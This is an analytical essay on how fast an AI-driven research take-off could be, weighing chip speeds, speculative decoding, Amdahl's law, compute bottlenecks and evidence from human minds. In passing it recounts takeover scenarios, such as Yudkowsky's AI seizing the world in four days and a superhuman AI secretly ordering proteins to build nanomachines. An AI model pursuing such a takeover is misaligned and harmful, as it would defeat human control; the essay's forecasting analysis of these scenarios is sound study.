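Real systems are slower than the formula suggests. Taneja and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, at 2.73 milliseconds per token on one chip. Dividing the work perfectly among eight chips would have cut this to 0.34 milliseconds, but they measured 1.43, or about 700 tokens a second. Removing the exchanges between chips, which ruins the output but shows how much they slow the model, raised the speed by only 43%. The rest of the shortfall comes from other delays, such as those within each chip. Their new method brings the model to roughly 830 tokens a second, about 100 times the speed of human thought. Since this is a small model on well-tuned software, the 1,700 tokens a second in the example looks optimistic for a model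 with 100 GB of active weights.

Adding chips eventually makes a model slower, because each exchange involves more participants. Epoch AI works out the best number of chips and finds that the shortest possible time per token for a large model is approximately

$$t_{\min} \approx 3\,(Xh)^{2/3}\left(\frac{W}{B}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $h$ is the time a signal takes to pass from one chip to the next. The exponents show which improvements matter most. Doubling the memory speed shortens the time per token by 21%, while halving the signal delay shortens it by 37%. Memory stacks became 16 times faster between 2013 and 2026, on Ma and Patterson's figures. By this formula, that alone would make models only two and a half times faster.

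Epoch AI also compares three generations of Nvidia chips and finds that each new one generated about 25% more tokens a second at the same cost per token. A tenfold increase at this pace would take about ten generations. The trend is a poor basis for a long-range forecast, because those generations came before developers cared much about the speed of a single stream. Users gain little from a chatbot that writes faster than they can read, but systems that reason at length before answering give chip designers an incentive to pursue speed.

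Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled 128 chips similar to Blackwell serving a single user. They calculated that this hardware could generate up to 2,100 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights, 776 with one of 405 billion, and 661 with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion but uses only some of them for each token. They expect faster types of memory to allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second even when the model has a long text to keep track of. They conclude that reaching 10,000 would take smaller models or better algorithms.

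2,800 tokens a second is about 330 times the speed of human thought, and 10,000 is about 1,200 times. Davies and colleagues leave out software delays, and they assume faster exchanges across 128 chips than Taneja and colleagues achieved with eight. A few hundred times human speed is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for today's kind of model on foreseeable chips. Anyone who forecasts thousands of times human speed has to explain what will replace one-token-at-a-time writing or the hardware it runs on.

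### Ways round the cap

The simplest way to speed up a model is to make it smaller. In measurements cited by Epoch AI, Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest was 67 times the size of the smallest but took only eight times as long per token. This fits Epoch AI's rule that speed falls with the square root of size, at least for models that use all their weights for every token. A model a quarter of the size therefore generates tokens about twice as fast, but if it needs twice as many tokens to solve the same problem, its speed ratio doesn't change. Epoch AI estimates that storing each weight in half as many bits cuts the time per token by only about 20%.

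Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is possible because the draft already exists. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one itself. The acceptance rule gives the text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

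If each drafted token has a probability $\alpha$ of acceptance and the small model drafts $\gamma$ at a time, Epoch AI gives the average number of tokens per pass as

$$V = \frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}{1-\alpha}.$$

At an 80% acceptance rate, drafting five tokens yields 3.4 tokens per pass, and even an endless draft would yield only five. At 50%, the limit is two. The method should therefore help most with predictable text and least when the large model produces an idea that the small one would not have produced, which is a drawback for research.

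Measured gains are smaller than these ceilings because drafting and checking also take time. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) found a 1.96-fold speed-up for a 70-billion-weight model serving one user. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a speed-up of more than 2.5-fold for a small model writing code. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speed-up of almost fivefold over plain writing, which is 30% faster than the strongest existing versions. Its method prepares new drafts while the large model is still checking the last one.

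The large model's 1,700 tokens a second can't simply be multiplied by five to get 8,500, because the small model that drafts for it also has to write one token at a time and wait for memory. The eight-billion-weight model that Taneja and colleagues timed needed 1.43 milliseconds per token, so it would be too slow to help draft for a large model that takes 0.6 milliseconds. The faster the large model gets, the harder it is to find a drafter that is both much quicker and good enough.

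Another option is to keep the weights in memory on the chip. Groq's chips do this and can read up to 80 TB a second, 24 times as much as Nvidia's H100. Yet in 2024 data cited by Epoch AI, Groq was generally only two to three times faster than the quickest service on Nvidia chips. This fits the formula for the shortest time, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9. Each Groq chip also holds only about 230 MB, so 100 GB of weights would need more than 400 of them. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and its rival Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, had to add external memory as models outgrew their chips.

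A wafer-sized chip also shortens the exchanges, because the signals never leave it. Davies and colleagues calculate that such a design could run the 70-billion-weight model 1.6 times as fast as ordinary chips when the text is short. At lower speeds it would be nearly ten times less cost-effective, and it couldn't run the model when the text is long. They work for Nvidia, which stands to benefit from the conclusion that conventional memory is the better choice overall, but Ma and Patterson, who work for a competitor, also consider on-chip memory insufficient.

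Diffusion models produce a rough version of the whole output at once, rather than one token at a time, and then refine it repeatedly. Ma and Patterson point out that this needs more arithmetic, which is relatively easy to supply, but not faster memory or communication. The rounds of refinement still have to happen in sequence. A model that writes 256 tokens in 32 rounds produces eight per round, but if a difficult argument of the same length takes 256 rounds, diffusion saves no steps. Their point about hardware leaves open how many rounds careful reasoning would take. Of all these methods, diffusion could change a forecast the most, but it has the least evidence behind it.

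### One fast mind or many slower ones

Chips that generate text for one user at top speed waste most of their capacity. Once a chip has fetched a set of weights, it can use them for hundreds of users with almost no extra memory reading. Each user then waits longer for the next token, because the chips have more work to do first. When Taneja and colleagues went from one user to 256, each token took more than 3.5 times as long, so total output rose by a factor of up to 73.

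The estimates by Davies and colleagues show the full range of this trade-off between speed and number of copies. The 128 chips they consider could run the 70-billion-weight model for one user at 2,100 tokens a second, or produce 822,000 tokens a second in total with each user receiving 42. By Steinhardt's measure, the first option is one mind at 250 times human speed. The second is about 20,000 minds at five times human speed, which together do almost 400 times as much thinking as the single fast one. Forecasters of a take-off therefore can't assume both the highest speed and the largest number of copies on the same hardware.

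A developer can also give up only a little speed and still run far more copies. For the same model, Davies and colleagues find that slowing each user's output by 7%, from 2,059 tokens a second to 1,913, raises output per watt nearly thirtyfold. The effect is weaker for the 405-billion-weight model, but with DeepSeek-V3, serving more users together again slows each of them only slightly and greatly raises output per watt. Serving many users also reduces the benefit of speculative decoding, which depends on idle arithmetic units. In *AgentSpec*'s tests, speculative decoding became slower than ordinary decoding once a system served more than 32 requests together.

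The trade-off between each user's speed and total output gets worse with long lines of thought. To write each new token, the model has to reread stored results for every earlier one. Users share the weights but not these stored results. When each user's text is 128,000 tokens long, the maximum total output in the example falls from 822,000 tokens a second to 26,000, though a single user's top speed drops only from 2,100 to 1,900. A model writing 1,700 tokens a second would reach 128,000 tokens in 75 seconds. A developer who wants many fast minds thinking at length would therefore face the higher cost almost immediately, unless the models discard or condense their earlier work.

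## Finding the work that faster thought cannot shorten

One cycle of AI research runs from an idea for a better system to a trained and tested successor. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person won't finish that cycle 50 times sooner, because some of the time goes on waiting for computers, equipment or other people. Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors bring limited gains when part of a program can't use them, and the same arithmetic applies to any process in which only one part speeds up. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of the cycle and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

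$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If thinking takes up 60% of the cycle and becomes 50 times faster, it shrinks to 1.2% of the original cycle time. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the new cycle takes 41.2% as long as the old one, making it about 2.4 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the cycle only 2.5 times faster.

| Thinking's share of the cycle | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 300 times faster | Infinitely fast |
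|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 75 | 100 |

Today's kind of model could run at most about a few hundred times faster than human thought on foreseeable chips. Raising the speed ratio $s$ from 10 to 300 shortens the cycle by only another 13% if the share spent thinking, $p$, is 60%, but cuts it to about an eighth of its length if $p$ is 99%. A forecaster who doesn't know $p$ therefore gains little from a precise estimate of $s$.

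The law implies an even smaller gain when a tool helps with only a small part of the work. *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading-group guides to Bostrom's book, gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

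Timesheets can give the wrong value of $p$. A researcher may plan the next experiment while the current one runs, but planning faster wouldn't shorten the cycle. $p$ should include only thinking that holds up the next step. It should also exclude work that AI can't yet do, since that continues at human pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If that work also made up 26% of the cycle's time, infinitely fast AI would speed up the cycle by a factor of 1.35. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

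### What fills the rest of the cycle

Training is the longest wait that anyone has estimated. Chan and colleagues write that training runs can take three months or more, and regard them as the most significant of the processes that simply take time. Developers can get around this wait, they note, by continuing to improve one model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. More efficient training could matter a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes three months to train today would take one month next year on the same hardware. Developers have tended to use such savings to train larger models instead, so the length of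 a run is partly their choice.

Smaller experiments come before the main run. Their durations vary too much for one typical figure, but their share of computing power indicates their importance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, including training that did not directly shape a public product.

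New chips take longer than either. Chan and colleagues estimate that the manufacturing and construction needed for better hardware take years, so they focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which would have to run on existing chips.

The length of human review is harder to estimate, and it increases when a model behaves badly in tests. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives weeks or months as the reaction time of governments and large bureaucracies, which is only a rough guide to how long a company takes to approve a model.

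Suppose a cycle takes 12 months at human pace: 7.2 months of thinking, a three-month training run, 1.2 months of waiting for smaller experiments, and 18 days of human review.

| Change | Length of cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 |
| Thinking 50 times faster | 4.9 months | 2.4 |
| Thinking 500 times faster | 4.8 months | 2.5 |
| Thinking 50 times faster, a fifth of the waiting for experiments | 4.0 months | 3.0 |
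| Thinking 50 times faster, half the training run | 3.4 months | 3.5 |
| Thinking 50 times faster, both other savings | 2.5 months | 4.8 |

Once thinking is 50 times faster, making it another ten times faster saves about four days, while halving the training run saves six weeks. The generation time also can't be shorter than the training run, however fast thinking becomes.

However, the researchers don't have to be idle during the run. At 50 times human speed, three months is 12.5 subjective years, which they could spend designing the next model. The cycles would be no shorter, but each might achieve more. How much more depends on what they can learn by thinking before the results arrive.

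### Does knowledge have to wait for experiments?

The writer Kevin Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His essay, The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), responds to a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and within days has tiny machines that build better ones. Kelly replies that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading all the literature and thinking, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and faster thought doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than real processes, but people still have to check them against reality. Kelly accepts that AI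 would speed up science and generate questions that no human would, but he denies that the discoveries would be instant.

His examples come from biology and physics. Most AI experiments run on computers and need no living cells, so the objection has less force against a software take-off than against the inventions that are supposed to follow one. Similarly, Chan and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate greatly, but accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

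Yudkowsky accepts part of Kelly's case. He writes that doubling the speed of all the world's astronomers would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics is at the other extreme, since the speed of thought is its main limit. He judges other fields by whether they use their equipment overnight. Most laboratories close so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are the scarce resource. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their equipment's time, so there the scarce resource is probably the equipment.

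This is a good test of what limits research now, but not of what would limit it after thinking sped up. In the 12-month example, making thinking 50 times faster cuts its share of the cycle from 60% to 3%. AI research may already fail the test, because a company that has spent billions on chips has little reason to leave them idle overnight. In that respect it resembles an observatory more than an ordinary laboratory.

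Yudkowsky also argues that a fast mind held back by slow equipment would work on improving the equipment, which has had less attention while human brains were the slowest part of the process. He concedes that this could still delay a take-off, because instruments take longer to build than software takes to rewrite. His main reply is that a fast mind might need few new observations. He pictures a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from the data it has. If such a mind could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, he expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon.

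Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting the structure of single proteins, and each side can cite it as evidence. It extracted far more from existing data than people had. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold is a narrow program, so this doesn't refute a claim about superintelligence, but it does show that solving one problem by computation can leave the next practical step as slow as before.

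Yudkowsky's picture also depends on extreme speed. He jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains of waiting 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. That implies a mind nearly two million times faster than ours. At 300 times human speed, four days is a little over three subjective years. By 2013, however, Yudkowsky expected most of the gains in an intelligence explosion to come from better algorithms.

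A better mind could also choose its experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this benefit. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction $r$ would lead to progress. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

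$$\pi = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r.$$

Each test takes a fixed time, whatever the agent's intelligence. Suppose one agent has $\beta = 0.9$, another has $\beta = 0.1$, and 10% of the hypotheses are productive. The first agent picks a productive hypothesis 91% of the time and the second 19%, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

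Good choices therefore reduce the number of tests without making any of them quicker. Luuk simulated agents that needed to make many discoveries one after another. Even an agent that chose perfectly took 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. The two simulations also differed in how the discoveries depended on one another, so test time may not explain the whole gap. When some steps in the faster simulation also needed authorisation, the advantage of an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ over one with $\beta = 0.1$ fell from 8.6 times to 2.8.

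The cap depends on the model's assumptions. If human researchers choose well only one time in a thousand, the limit is a thousandfold, and nobody has measured $\beta$ for AI research. Luuk's agents also cannot invent a cheaper test, stop a failing one early or think of a hypothesis that isn't in the pool, all of which a better AI researcher might do. The model is most useful as an answer to the vague claim that a superintelligence would "need fewer experiments", because using it requires a forecaster to say how many fewer.

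### Why more copies can't replace speed

Developers can run many copies of an AI more cheaply than one very fast copy, so it matters whether copies can shorten the thinking by dividing it among themselves. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to illustrate this in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle, several people can fill in different squares at once. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as solving one hard one, but extra people speed up only the easy ones.

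Computer scientists distinguish parallel problems from serial ones by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. To add up a million numbers, processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Doubling the list adds only one round. A problem counts as parallel if a reasonable number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds that grows this slowly, roughly as some power of the logarithm of its size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. An example is Rule 110, a row of cells updated repeatedly by eight simple rules. Nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row much faster than working through the rows before it.

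Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical question answering, sequential decisions and the simulation of many moving bodies are also inherently serial. Their argument assumes that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven. It also concerns the hardest cases of each problem. They concede that a parallel method might handle most practical cases, or give a close enough answer.

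They also prove that diffusion models, which refine a whole text in repeated rounds, can't solve inherently serial problems in general if each round uses a network of fixed depth, however many rounds there are. Language models can solve these problems by writing out their reasoning one step at a time. This counts against the hope that diffusion could make a single mind faster by letting it do difficult reasoning without writing one token at a time.

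For a research project, we can separate the two kinds of work with a simple bound. Let $W$ be the total work, in days for a single person, and $D$ the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. With $n$ workers who each think $s$ times faster than a person, the project takes at least

$$T = \frac{\max(W/n,\ D)}{s} \text{ days}.$$

Suppose a project requires 10,000 person-days of work, and its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes 200 days. Fifty people would need at least 200 days to finish it, and so would a million, because adding people doesn't shorten the chain. Fifty minds working at ten times human speed could finish in 20 days, because speed shortens every step in the chain as well as the rest of the work.

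Nobody knows how long such chains are in AI research, though there are hints from history. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast. He thinks human science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. *Superintelligence 6* adds the example of renewable energy, where funding rose steeply around 1980 but measures of progress responded surprisingly little.

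Yudkowsky's most vivid case is the 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but still lost. Kasparov was apparently reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example.

These cases could show that discoveries have to come in sequence, but they could equally show that people are bad at working together. Chess players can't copy one expert's understanding into 5,000 heads, whereas AI copies start with the same skills and might share much more of what they learn. Copies could therefore do much better than human teams if the problem is poor coordination, but not if discoveries have to come in sequence.

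Copies also have to share computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top human researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Leading companies employ thousands. If a million AI researchers shared the experimental computing that 2,000 people use now, each would have one five-hundredth as much. Their thinking would also take up computing power. According to an OpenAI announcement cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Faster researchers would lengthen the queue to run experiments, since each would finish designing an experiment sooner.

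### The dispute over scarce computing power

Whether that queue would stop a software-only take-off depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, $\sigma$ is 2. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and plentiful thought can largely replace scarce computing, but when it is below 1, they are complements and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

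The usual formula for the pace of research is

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $K$ is computing power, $L$ is the amount of thinking and $\alpha$ is the weight on computing. Amdahl's law is the special case in which $\sigma$ is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and thinking 50 times faster, the formula gives the same speed-up of 2.4. The formula treats ten times as many researchers and researchers ten times as fast as the same thing, so it doesn't capture the difference between serial and parallel work.

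The next table sets computing power to its present level and gives both inputs equal weight.

| $\sigma$ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Unless $\sigma$ is close to zero, the first tenfold increase in thinking speeds up research by a factor of about two to five. The disagreement is mostly about the effect of further increases.

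Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the sceptical case from a post by Epoch AI before answering it. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research, so it turned to other industries. One study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that, at that value, a software-only "singularity" would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

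Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without considering how clever or fast they are. Long-run studies tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and fast AIs might reorganise in days. Forethought also finds the implied ceilings on progress implausible. It doubts that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given how much they could do with smaller experiments, better designs and early stopping.

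The last of these points relies on judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers. The ceiling also depends on $\alpha$. With $\sigma$ at 0.7, lowering the weight on computing from 50% to 30% raises the ceiling from 5 to 17, and raising the weight to 70% lowers the ceiling to 2.3. Someone who finds a ceiling of five absurd might therefore be objecting to the equal weights rather than the elasticity.

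Forethought also argues that experiments needn't stay scarce even if chips do, because as algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments at any given level of AI ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models give reliable results, and the number of those doesn't rise, because the largest models grow too. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so experiments near that size have become scarcer, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is fair evidence against a tight bottleneck, but weaker evidence about a take-off, because companies were also hiring rapidly over that decade and could look for other ways to make progress.

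Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ for AI research directly, using wages, staff numbers, computing prices and estimated computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for $\sigma$, which would make thought and computing substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models. Each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thought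 achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that is nine times the computing used for final training runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect either elasticity if the ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could affect both, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second elasticity could be badly wrong.

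The second estimate has another weakness. It adjusts for training computing but assumes that research computing is a fixed fraction of it, so computing cancels out and the result depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. Whatever the true role of experiments, the method would have returned an elasticity of zero if staff numbers hadn't responded to prices.

The two sides disagree most about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, many fast researchers can make progress on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from Forethought, OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that such experiments may reveal little about the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms for initial training improved efficiency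 by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale, which gives the sceptics some support. If the finding is right, small experiments would understate some of the most valuable improvements or miss them altogether.

Forethought is less confident in its conclusion than its list of objections might suggest. It estimates that $\sigma$ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and says the difference matters little in the early stages. The table shows a threefold difference by the time thinking has grown a thousandfold, from a pace of 10 to one of 32. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10–40%. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year, without new hardware. That is a demanding definition, and a much smaller gain could still be a fast take-off.

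Models also differ in which elasticity they use. The $\sigma$ in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is below 1 too, but it describes how well one research task can replace another. Because the model leaves out experimental computing, it can't help settle this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could help by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

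### What happens when programmers speed up

Software development already provides a test of how much speeding up one step speeds up the whole process. In July 2026, He et al. reported that pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) had reached 2.09 times their baseline. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

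The second result looks much like what Amdahl's law predicts. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, a 1.3-fold increase in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of a range, developers may have put more into each release, and some of the extra code may have been of little use. Even so, it shows that the increase in code would be a misleading measure of the increase in finished products.

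Neither study gives a value of $p$ for AI research. A software team may have to wait for customers, managers or other teams, while an AI researcher can often score a new training method automatically. That would make faster thinking more valuable in AI research than in ordinary software. On the other hand, testing an idea in AI research can take thousands of chips, which most software projects don't need. Pull requests are also a poor measure of research progress, because one small change can matter more than hundreds of others.

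In the AI industry, too, activity has risen more than estimated productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the gain at roughly four times. These estimates are people's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues consider their size hard to interpret but see a clear upward trend.

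They also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least where checking requires a large experiment, such as designing a new kind of model. Progress could therefore speed up and then stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%. Another tenfold improvement to the same stage cuts the remaining cost by only about 8%, because nearly all of it is now in the stage that AI hasn't improved.

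## Judging what human mental disorders show about limits on minds

Even where thinking does set the pace of research, a take-off needs minds that keep working properly as they become more capable. Human minds are the most capable ones with a long record, and some people see that record as a warning. Greater intelligence seems useful almost everywhere, so natural selection should have kept increasing it, yet the earliest members of our species, about 300,000 years ago, already had brains roughly as large as ours. If brains stopped growing because minds break down beyond a certain point, disorders such as schizophrenia may be a sign that humans are close to that limit, and an AI pushed past human level might reach it too.

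Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, asks what evidence we have that human intelligence is not already at the maximum. He argues that every physical quantity known to science, such as temperature or speed, is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and its limit could be close to us. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises an argument by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig that improving mental abilities can involve trade-offs. Drugs such as Ritalin often help only people whose attention is poor to begin with, and can make others perform worse. An excessively vivid memory is a burden, as in post-traumatic stress disorder. Hills thinks such trade-offs make a "supermind" unlikely.

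The attention result, at least, doesn't require a limit on ability. Suppose a researcher tries one approach after another. After $t$ hours an approach has yielded a fraction $1 - e^{-t}$ of what it can give, and preparing the next one takes an hour. The yield per hour is

$$R(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-t}}{t + 1}.$$

This peaks at 0.32 when the researcher spends about 70 minutes on each approach. It falls to 0.21 if the researcher gives up after 20 minutes, and to 0.20 if they persist for four hours. A drug that makes people persist longer therefore helps those who give up too soon but harms those already at the peak. A mind that did everything ten times faster, including preparation, would instead need a tenth of the time for each approach and achieve ten times as much per hour.

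The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed a harsher trade-off to explain why schizophrenia persists. It affects about 1% of people and depends heavily on genes, but those who have it have far fewer children (Nesse, 2019), so natural selection should have removed the genetic variants responsible. In *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia* (2004), Nesse suggested that selection for social thinking had pushed some useful mental trait close to a point where the system fails catastrophically. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he compares this with racehorses, whose leg bones have become longer, thinner and more fragile because people breed them for speed.

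*The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia* (Mitteroecker and Merola, 2024) turned this into a mathematical model. The number of children rises steadily with a trait until the trait crosses a threshold, where fertility drops sharply. *Schizophrenia Is the Price We Pay for Minds Poised Near the Edge*, an essay in the newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins, gives the model's inputs: 1% of people are past the threshold and have half as many children as they otherwise would.

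A simplified version of the model shows that a benefit too small for anyone to notice could keep a whole species near the threshold. If the trait follows a bell curve, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Raising everyone's trait by a small amount $\delta$, in standard deviations, moves a further $0.0267\,\delta$ of the population past it. Each of those people loses half their expected children, so the overall loss is $0.0133\,\delta$. Selection stops raising the trait when the benefit to everyone else equals that loss, which happens if each standard deviation of the trait increases the number of children by about 1.3%. Mitteroecker and Merola's figure is 1.35%.

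### Why natural selection might have stopped

Even if this is right about people, it may be weak evidence about machines. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg offered a way to judge this in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), their guide to human enhancement. For any proposed improvement, they ask why we haven't already evolved it. Conditions may have changed, so that an old trade-off no longer applies. Selection may have favoured something other than what we value. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the better design, because it lacked the materials, couldn't reach it by small steps or had too little time. If none of these answers fits, we should suspect a limit we don't yet understand.

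Applied to intelligence, their test separates three readings of the human record:

| Reading | What we should find | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A law for all minds | Breakdown becomes more likely as ability rises, whatever the mind is made of | A take-off could slow or stall |
| A cost of this biology | The limits come from neurons, energy supply, genes or birth | Little, unless the AI copies a brain |
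| A mismatch of values | Ability stops paying in children while thought stays sound | Almost nothing |

Some disadvantages of a larger brain are plainly biological. A larger head makes birth more dangerous, and a larger brain needs more energy, which was a serious problem for our ancestors but is a minor one for a software company.

There is also good evidence that natural selection doesn't always favour the traits people value. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* (Lawn, Sallis and colleagues, 2019) used genetic data from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British adults. Among some 330,000 of them, genetic variants associated with longer education also tended to be associated with fewer children, with a genetic correlation of −0.35. Selection in modern Britain may therefore be acting against a trait that most parents want for their children. Contraception and long careers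 make this a poor guide to prehistory, but it shows that a trait can stop spreading for reasons unrelated to mental stability.

### Are the cleverest people less stable?

If minds became unstable as they grew more intelligent, the most intelligent people should have more mental disorders. Ruth Karpinski and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2018 survey of 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Of those surveyed, 26.7% said they had a diagnosed mood disorder and 20% an anxiety disorder, compared with about 10% for each nationally.

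People choose whether to join Mensa and whether to answer surveys, so the sample may be biased. If clever people had mood disorders at the national rate of 10%, but those who had one were three times as likely to join and reply, they would make up 0.3 out of every 1.2 respondents, or 25%. That is close to the figure Karpinski and colleagues found. Nobody has shown that the bias is this large, but the survey had no comparison group of its own, so it can't rule the bias out.

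*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) provides much better evidence than the Mensa survey. It avoided much of that survey's selection problem by using UK Biobank, whose members did not join because of their intelligence. It compared 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the average for their age with a much larger group of ordinary scorers. The high scorers had no more mental disorders overall, and their odds of general anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder were about a third lower. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general public, so its absolute rates may be too low. That matters less for a comparison between two groups of volunteers, unless illness reduced participation more among high scorers than among others.

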